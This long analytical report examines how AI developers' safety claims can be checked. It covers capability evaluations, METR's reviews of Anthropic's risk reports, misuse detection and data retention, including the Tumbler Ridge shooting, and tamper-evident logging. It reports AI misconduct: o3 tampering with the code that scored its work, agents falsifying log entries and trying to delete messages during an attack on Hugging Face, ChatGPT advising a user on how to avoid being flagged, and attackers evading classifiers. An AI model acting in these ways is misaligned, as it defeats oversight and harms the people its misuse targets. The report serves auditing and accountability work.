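In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. One of its researchers found that the automatic grader had marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and others had results that varied at random and could not be matched exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used less restrictive scaffolding, the score rose to 95%. CORE-Bench does not measure a dangerous capability, but a faulty grader could also make a model appear to lack one.

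Reading the runs can also lead evaluators to lower a score. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its results. On a larger set of software tasks, where the model usually could not see how the scoring worked, it cheated in under 1% of runs. Someone who had only the scores could have mistaken the cheating for research skill.

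Later that year, METR used the same approach to check GPT-5 for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, not on the transcripts alone.

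No outsider in these cases overturned a finding of "no dangerous capability" by reading the failed runs, and there seems to be no public example of anyone doing so. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the findings are sound, because outsiders have seldom had access to the transcripts.

### The complaint that the reports don't support their conclusions

Developers publish their test results in model reports, also called system cards. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain, especially for biology and hacking, why their results showed that a model was safe when the model often seemed to do well on the tests. It also argued that the companies' tests didn't bring out all that their models could do, and that outsiders could not tell how much this mattered.

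For example, OpenAI wrote in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological weapons, implying that they could not yet do so. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to measure further improvement, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind. The same post criticises Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because on at least one test the model seemed capable of more than Anthropic had got it to do.

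One reply is that a high score on a short test does not make a model dangerous. Real projects require remembering a great deal and learning along the way, which the tests of the time hardly measured. If so, a developer could reasonably require very high scores before declaring a model dangerous, and weak elicitation would matter less. This is a fair defence of the conclusions, but the companies should have made it in their reports, where readers could examine it. It is also less convincing now, because a year later hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised a real attack on Hugging Face.

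A developer can also avoid the problem by acting as if the model has the dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could help make biological weapons, but it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Nobody needs to see transcripts of the model failing tests to accept that decision. The complaint matters most when a developer cites such failures as a reason to do without a safeguard.

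### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

STREAM, a reporting standard published in August 2025, addresses many of these complaints for chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to disclose:

- which threat a test is relevant to, and what score would suggest that the model is or is not dangerous;
- how they built and graded the test, with a sample of its content;
- which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance;
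- the scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- how well people did on the same test;
- how they reached their conclusion, including what evidence would have led to a different one.

For a question-and-answer benchmark, the sample is an example question with its answer. That is nearly a full transcript, because each run is one question and one reply. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so the equivalent sample would be the complete record of a run.

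*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. By contrast, METR's November assessment of Anthropic disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

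A sample transcript is much better evidence if someone other than the developer picks it. In the example above, 50 of the 80 failures had a cause other than inability, so five failed runs chosen at random would include at least one of those 50 more than 99% of the time. Faulty tests tend to produce many misleading failures, so a reader could discover in an afternoon that a score is too low, though working out the correct score would take longer. This makes capability claims much easier to check than claims that no incident occurred, for which a reader may have to read millions of transcripts.

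### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

As models improve, they pass the tests that developers once used to show what models could not do. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work on its own. Anthropic still argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and a later version in November.

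| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's main evidence | A survey of 16 staff | Measures of how much AI was speeding up its research |
| What METR saw | The survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations and some internal monitoring results | The private risk report, scores of unreleased models, training data and staff interviews |
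| METR's view of the risk | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this | Low, but Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In place of the tests, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would both have chosen that answer, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey would not have shown that the risk was very low.

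Five employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Most of them then said they had been thinking of a different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. Checking only the worrying answers can lower the estimate of the model's capability but never raise it. In the survey, Anthropic also described it as one of its main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

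METR's more basic objection was that even if Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a researcher, it might dramatically speed up research that people still directed, which could create the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The deciding evidence was METR's own tests of the model and the public's use of Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had used similar reasoning about the risk of sabotage by the same model, after several weeks of public use. Both arguments depend on something not having happened. This is reasonable here because a company that had automated its research would have trouble hiding it and might well publicize it. The same reasoning would be much weaker for biological weapons, because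 a successful user would keep quiet.

By August the saturated tests had become a bigger problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's new report also covered models that the public had never used, so METR could no longer rely on months of public use without bad news.

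This time the disagreement was about the speed of progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold is met when progress is, or looks likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version were unlikely to guess that the speed-up might be only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement.

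METR's fuller assessment of October's data found about the same level. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The earlier period may also have been slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the ratio. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at that point, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

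Cotra thinks these findings show that the company has crossed its threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the estimates are so uncertain, METR's "plausible" seems the safest description of the situation in July.

Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

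In May, readers could check most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, because it was in METR's published test results and the public record. In November, they could check the benchmark analysis but little else. METR's greater access did change the answer, but it is hard to say by how much because the models and Anthropic's threshold had also changed. METR never ran the unreleased models or asked to. It relied on Anthropic's records of their scores, so its review would probably not have caught a faulty grader like the one on CORE-Bench.

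### The case against publishing test transcripts

Developers have two good reasons not to publish the transcripts of dangerous capability tests. The first is that if a model succeeds at breaking into a server or planning the production of a toxin, others could follow the transcript to do the same. A transcript of a near miss can be almost as useful to an expert who spots the mistake.

Publication can also spoil the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a later model may be trained on the solution and score higher without being more capable. This error is at least cautious, since it makes the model look more capable than it is. It would be worse if the model learned to recognise the test and behave differently during it. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.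 Good replacement tests are also slow to write, particularly in biology, where few people have the expertise.

These reasons are stronger for some runs than for others. An attacker learns nothing from a transcript in which the model refuses at once or spends an hour trying to install a missing program. Publishing runs from a saturated test does little to reduce its usefulness, so Anthropic could probably publish some of the runs that its models now pass, provided that the task itself is harmless. Anthropic said its November redactions protected trade secrets, but the log of a failed hacking exercise would reveal hardly any.

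Vetted evaluators can read the transcripts without exposing their contents to the public or putting the answers into future training data. Anthropic has already shared related material. For a 2025 review, it gave METR the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds (METR, 2025). Developers could also publish how many of a model's failures came from refusals, broken tools, step limits and apparent sandbagging, as in the example above, without releasing any of the commands.

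## When a developer says it detected no misuse

A developer runs its own capability tests, so it knows which runs to check. Misuse is harder to find because it happens among an enormous number of ordinary conversations, and the people responsible try to make theirs look ordinary too. Even a developer's own studies may leave out some of those conversations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people using the Claude app but not businesses using the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software.

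### How developers look for misuse

Detection usually starts with classifiers that score prompts and replies for danger. This is difficult mainly because serious misuse is rare. In an invented example, a service has 100 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would produce 90 real alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If the company's reviewers can read only 5,000 alerts a day, it has to raise the score that triggers an alert, and it will miss some of the 90. So what a developer detects depends partly on how many reviewers it employs.

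Scoring each exchange separately also misses misuse that is spread over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, neither of which looks alarming by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time. The classifier may fail to flag the ones that work, and the developer's records would then show a few hundred refusals and no successful misuse.

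Reviewing an account's whole history can reveal these patterns, but a user can open a second account or split the work between ChatGPT and Claude, so neither company sees all of it.

Human reviewers then decide whether a flagged user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. A company that counts only the cases it refers to the police could truthfully report very few threats even if it banned thousands of accounts for violent content.

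Developers also learn of misuse from tips, but the victim of a fraudulent email rarely knows which model wrote it, if any did. Police requests don't help much with unknown misuse either, because OpenAI requires each request to identify the account and the period (OpenAI, 2025). This is good for privacy, but it means the police can only follow up on people they already suspect. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and handed over data in response to 62, covering 84 accounts.

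### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Six of the dead were at the local secondary school, and the other two were the shooter's mother and half-brother. About ten days later, the public learned that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

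OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that staff had reviewed it, banned it and decided not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the OpenAI vice president who signed the letter, wrote that "we did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI was reporting that it had found nothing that met its own threshold for telling the police. The company had since relaxed its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

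How OpenAI reached the original decision is in dispute. Fortune (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. Records of who reviewed the account and what they recommended could settle much of the dispute, and the plaintiffs may get them through discovery. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

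After the ban, the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. Until then, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had detected no further misuse by this person.

The public learned what the accounts contained only in late September, when Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones* published a report based on large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his report. The accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and, on the day of the attack, questions about when school shootings happen. ChatGPT had sometimes refused to engage, but it had also told the shooter how to avoid getting flagged again. OpenAI would not tell Follman whether its systems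 had ever flagged the second account. It has said it was not aware of the account before the shooting, but that would be true even if its systems had flagged the account and nobody had read the alert.

Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting law with a lower threshold than OpenAI's would probably have covered the first account, but it would have covered the second only if OpenAI had noticed it.

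### How long the records last

Follman could read the chats because someone still had them. The table lists the retention terms that OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing in November 2026 and that Google was publishing in May 2026, and it marks older terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours if the user turns saving off (2025) |
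| Business API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini API (2025) |
| Flagged content | Longer where "reasonably necessary" to prevent harm, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | No separate period found; chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Zero-retention contracts | No prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No prompts or replies, except to comply with law or combat misuse; classifier results | Available to approved Google Cloud customers (2025) |
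| Changes in 2026 | August: previewed a way to scan logs that the customer holds | June: 30-day minimum for the most capable models; September: temporary exemptions | None found in these periods |

Users largely control how long developers keep unflagged consumer chats. OpenAI (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*) and Anthropic (*How long do you store my data?*) both promise to erase a deleted chat within 30 days, with exceptions for security or legal reasons. Someone planning a crime can destroy the evidence if no classifier has flagged the chat. Google keeps chats that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. When users turned saving off, Google kept chats for only 72 hours (Google, 2025), which left little history to search for a pattern.

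Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets fixed limits on how long the company keeps business customers' flagged material, while OpenAI gives itself more discretion. Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator could later learn that a classifier had flagged something, but perhaps not what it had flagged.

Zero data retention became a point of competition between AI developers in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it said the rule would be unpopular but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI then announced that it could serve zero-retention customers without keeping their data. Within two weeks Anthropic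 was offering eligible businesses a temporary exemption. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that this followed pushback from customers who handle sensitive information. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the exemption to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on exempt traffic, but by its August reasoning they are not enough to catch sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

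OpenAI and Anthropic are replacing full deletion with customer-held logs that automated systems scan. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company will see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation, unless the customer shares it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which alerts go to the customer's own staff for review.

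This is probably better for safety than scoring each request and forgetting it, and much better for privacy than sending a bank's records to Anthropic. It should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen password, which is one of the cases Anthropic has in mind, but it works less well if the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a guilty one. If no alert goes off, the developer has no conversations to reread, and an outsider who wanted to check would have to ask every customer separately.

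### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires some logs to be kept for a minimum period. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the company that provides such a system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, such as an employer screening job applicants. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, these duties are set to apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

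Even then, they won't require OpenAI to keep ordinary ChatGPT conversations at all, because a general chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system. A log of "events" also doesn't necessarily include every prompt and reply.

European privacy law, by contrast, limits how long a company can keep personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping it for longer than its purpose requires. People can also ask for their data to be erased, and the company normally has a month to respond. But the GDPR sets no maximum number of days, and it makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The 30-day period is therefore the companies' choice, and a developer with a good security reason could defend a longer one. The AI Act's six-month minimums apply only where privacy law doesn't provide otherwise, which reduces the conflict between the two laws.

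### Misuse in January, a question in April

On 15 January a business customer uses a developer's API to write messages for defrauding pensioners. No classifier flags the conversations, and the developer deletes them on 14 February, after 30 days. On 15 April a regulator asks whether anyone has used the model for fraud since the start of the year.

The developer searches everything it has and truthfully answers that it detected no misuse. But its unflagged logs go back only to 16 March, so they cover 30 of the 105 days in question, or about 29%. Even a perfect search could not have found the January fraud.

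| Record | Does it survive in April? | What the regulator can contest with it |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's conversations | No | Nothing |
| Account, billing and usage records | Probably | Whether the customer was active at the time, and how heavily |
| Other customers' flagged conversations | Yes, under Anthropic's terms | Whether reviewers wrongly cleared any of them |
| The messages the pensioners received | If they kept them | Whether a fraud happened, and when |
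| The January version of the classifier | If the developer saved it | How much fraud it would have missed |

The old January classifier may be the most useful of these. The regulator could write test conversations that produce messages like the ones the pensioners received, and have the developer run the classifier on them. If it flagged only a fifth of them, the developer's statement that it had detected no misuse would deserve little weight, although nobody could prove that this customer had used the model.

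If the classifier had flagged the conversations in January, a developer with Anthropic's terms could still have had them in April. If a reviewer had wrongly cleared them, someone could then have corrected the mistake.

### Four ways to keep more

People who want better evidence disagree about what developers should keep. The table applies four options to the January fraud.

| Option | Would the conversations survive until April? | Privacy cost |
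|---|---|---|
| Six months' retention for everyone | Yes | Everyone's conversations stay exposed to thieves, staff and legal demands for longer |
| Longer retention for flagged material | No, because nothing flagged them | Falls on flagged users, most of whom may be innocent |
| A random sample in escrow, meaning that an independent body controls access | Some might, depending on the size of the sample | A few users, picked by chance, lose the power to delete a conversation |
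| Preservation after an incident | Only if someone raised the alarm by 14 February | Small if it covers named accounts; large if it covers everyone, as when a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats |

Keeping everyone's conversations for six months would be best for investigators, but a service that now deletes them after 30 days would hold six times as many at any moment. Businesses have objected even to 30-day retention.

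Keeping flagged material for longer is the easiest option, and Anthropic already does it. But in the earlier example of 100 million conversations a day, more than 99.9% of the alerts were false, so the burden would fall mostly on people such as crime novelists and security researchers.

Preserving logs after an incident suits events that everyone notices. It would have worked well for Tumbler Ridge, where police knew within days whose accounts mattered. It is less suited to fraud, because victims may take months to realise what happened.

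A random sample would keep some of the conversations the classifiers missed with the least extra storage. Keeping 1% of conversations for a further five months would add only about 5% to what a developer with a 30-day retention period already holds. If the January fraud took 100 conversations, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 1% chance of including any particular one. OpenAI already reserves the right to keep a sample of some business customers' requests for automated safety review, so sampling is evidently practical. That arrangement still lacks an outsider who controls access to the sample.

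Another choice is whether to sample single conversations or whole accounts. Sampling single conversations would miss the kind of pattern that built up in the Tumbler Ridge accounts, but whole accounts are far easier to trace to a person, as AOL's users found. Neither kind of sample would include zero-retention customers unless their contracts required them to keep a sample too.

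## Whether the logs can be trusted

A log a developer has kept can still mislead readers if someone has altered it or part of it is missing. The Hugging Face records are the best public evidence on how often this happens, because METR compared two sets of them and published the flaws it found.

### The state of the Hugging Face records

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. But most transcripts seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was that the agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest entries. Some transcripts also stopped early, and METR could not tell how many. OpenAI also said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps for individual actions with the time and computing power available.

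By the end, METR had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Lost data probably explains most of the gap, because METR seemed to have the author's transcript for all but about one of the 100 randomly chosen messages it traced.

METR found that agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because its search missed some cases that it knew about from other work. METR described the cases it found as small, obvious tests. More skilful falsification might have gone undetected, but METR thought this unlikely because it would have expected to see some attempts of middling quality as well. The agents also showed little sign of trying to fake their chains of thought, so a reader could compare an agent's stated plans with the actions in the log.

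The message board is not fully secure evidence, because agents had administrator rights over the machines it ran on by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and it doubted that they had changed much, but it could not check this without transcripts from those last days, which it did not have.

### Three threats to a log

| Threat | Evidence from the Hugging Face case | Outside check | What the check would still miss |
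|---|---|---|---|
| The developer selects or edits the logs | The first set of transcripts held about 30% of the attack activity | A list of runs that an outsider receives as each run starts, and fingerprints of the logs lodged outside the company | A run that the developer never listed |
| The recording system loses data | Resets and transcripts that stop early | Numbered entries, and a second record of the same events | The content of the lost entries, unless the second record has it |
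| The recorded model alters the record | Falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts | A recorder that the model cannot reach, and a second record kept elsewhere | Actions that leave no trace outside the model's own environment |

OpenAI's attestation addresses only the first threat. An employee could honestly sign it without knowing what the recording system had lost or what the agents had falsified. The attestation would also be more credible if a false statement carried a penalty. The EU's AI Office can fine a company for misleading it, but a company that misled METR would risk only its reputation.

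### How a hash chain exposes a later change

The standard defence against editing is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The recorder works as follows:

1. It writes an entry.
2. It computes a hash from that entry together with the previous entry's hash.
3. It stores the new hash beside the entry and repeats this for the next one.
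4. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside party.

In symbols, *h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), so each hash depends on everything before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
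|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read 12 files | 7 × 100 + 12 = 712 | 712 |
| 2 | Agent sent 40 files to an outside address | 7 × 712 + 40 = 5,024 | 024 |
| 3 | Agent deleted 5 files | 7 × 24 + 5 = 173 | 173 |

The developer gives METR the final hash, 173, that evening. A month later, someone changes the 40 in entry 2 to 0. The hash of entry 2 should now be 984, but the stored hash is still 024. If the forger replaces the stored hash, the hash of entry 3 is wrong too, because 7 × 984 + 5 is 6,893 and the hash should now be 893. The forger can also replace that, which makes the whole chain consistent, but its final hash no longer matches the 173 that METR holds. Without METR's copy, nobody could have told the rewritten chain from the original.

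With this toy function, the forger could also bring the last hash back to 173 by changing entry 3 to "deleted 285 files". SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

A cryptographic hash of a log reveals practically nothing about the log's contents. Developers who worry about their trade secrets could therefore lodge hashes without showing anyone the logs. They would give up only the ability to change the logs later without getting caught.

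### Cost and maturity

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder of this kind for AI agents. It took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends on a web request, and it stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. They stored the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They projected that storing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and about $6,900 on Ethereum's main network.

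They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them, missing only the last entry because no later hash depended on it. Adding a separate fingerprint for each batch of events allowed them to detect changes there too. But when they wrote a second, conflicting version of the log, only the hashes stored externally exposed it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that a log kept entirely on an organisation's own systems may show tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the organisation.

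A blockchain is probably unnecessary for AI developers. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where everyone already trusts it. A developer could send the same hash of its logs to METR, UK AISI and a regulator, and anyone forging the logs would then have to corrupt all three.

Hash chains can also work with deletion rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases old content but keeps the fingerprints, so the chain still passes verification. A chat service that deletes conversations after 30 days could use this to show how many it had held and when it erased each one, but nobody could read the deleted conversations.

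These systems are still research prototypes. Bindschaedler and colleagues worked mostly with synthetic events, plus 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent. They also chose not to record chains of thought, partly because model providers may forbid it. Leaving them out would be a serious omission in an investigation like METR's, which relied on the agents' reasoning to explain the attack. No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it gives hashes of its logs to an outsider.

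### What an unbroken chain leaves open

A hash chain proves that nobody changed an entry after the last hash covering it was lodged. It doesn't prove that the recorder wrote down everything or that the entries were true when written. If OpenAI had chained its transcripts in July, the chain would have preserved the falsified entries. It might have helped reveal the resets, because a wiped entry would have left a gap in the numbering or a mismatch with a lodged hash.

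Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log alone cannot show that it is complete. Suppose an agent's log contains two permitted actions. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have done something forbidden that the log omits. The log and every hash computed from it are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. If that verdict is "the agent behaved", it is wrong in the second case.

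Zhao cites an experiment in a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Standards writers have started to require tamper-evident logs, but a log can meet the standard and still omit details that a checker needs. According to Zhao, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, requires such logs for AI agents. The draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A compliant log could prove that an agent sent an email on Tuesday without showing whether it went to a colleague or a newspaper.

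### Independent second records

An investigator needs a second record of the same events, from a different source, to find out what a log left out. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have found a way to send email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot yet tell which of these happened, but can identify the unlogged email and ask about it.

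Reviewers have to compare the agent's log with the email gateway's records in both directions. Looking up each gateway record in the log finds emails missing from the log, and looking up each log entry at the gateway finds logged emails that never went out.

Network logs, which list connections between machines, are the easiest second record for an AI developer to get. UK AISI first noticed its agent's misbehaviour in them. They usually show where data went and how much was sent, but encryption hides the content. The developer normally keeps these logs itself, so they can be used to check the model but not the developer.

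Cloud providers keep another set of logs. Amazon's CloudTrail service, for example, records what happens in a customer's account and signs summaries of the record so that later changes can be detected. A developer that rented its test machines from Amazon could not easily rewrite these logs. But Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the scheme relies on trusting Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a sceptic might want a further record when checking Anthropic's claims.

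Victims' logs are the most independent, since neither the model nor the developer wrote them. Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off matched the transcripts. However, a victim's log covers only the victim's systems, and somebody has to know to check it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

By this standard, the message board was a second record but not an independent one, because agents wrote it, OpenAI's servers stored it and OpenAI's staff copied it. It still made selective disclosure harder, because OpenAI could have hidden an agent completely only by removing its transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to it. The full copy held about 20 million files and folders, and METR received the 1.2 million whose names began with the agents' usual marker. METR examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded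 that they did not look like deliberate messages.

An outsider can use a second record to refute a claim that nothing went wrong much more easily than to support one. To support the claim, the outsider would need a recorder that every relevant action had to pass through, and agents that are good at hacking may find a way around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the recording gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for a developer to switch off the recorder unnoticed, but they have not built it.

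### Proving which model wrote a reply

A developer could also hand over a genuine-looking transcript from a different model. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, auditors who saw only a model's answers could not detect a substitution. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would expose one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. With such a proof, an auditor could confirm that the public is using the model that evaluators tested.

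The most advanced example is FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside collaborators released in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a developer first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, and can then prove that this exact model generated a particular reply. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the proof reveals nothing about the weights and can be checked on an ordinary processor.

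Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the time and computing resources needed for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving uses roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

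That still takes a lot of computation, but it is a large improvement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use, citing work from 2024. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) managed 86 to 174 tokens a minute on much smaller models.

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but gives a weaker guarantee, which suits providers whom auditors check repeatedly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, which can reveal a changed model or prompt. Checkers have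 to repeat the calculations, so they need the model itself.

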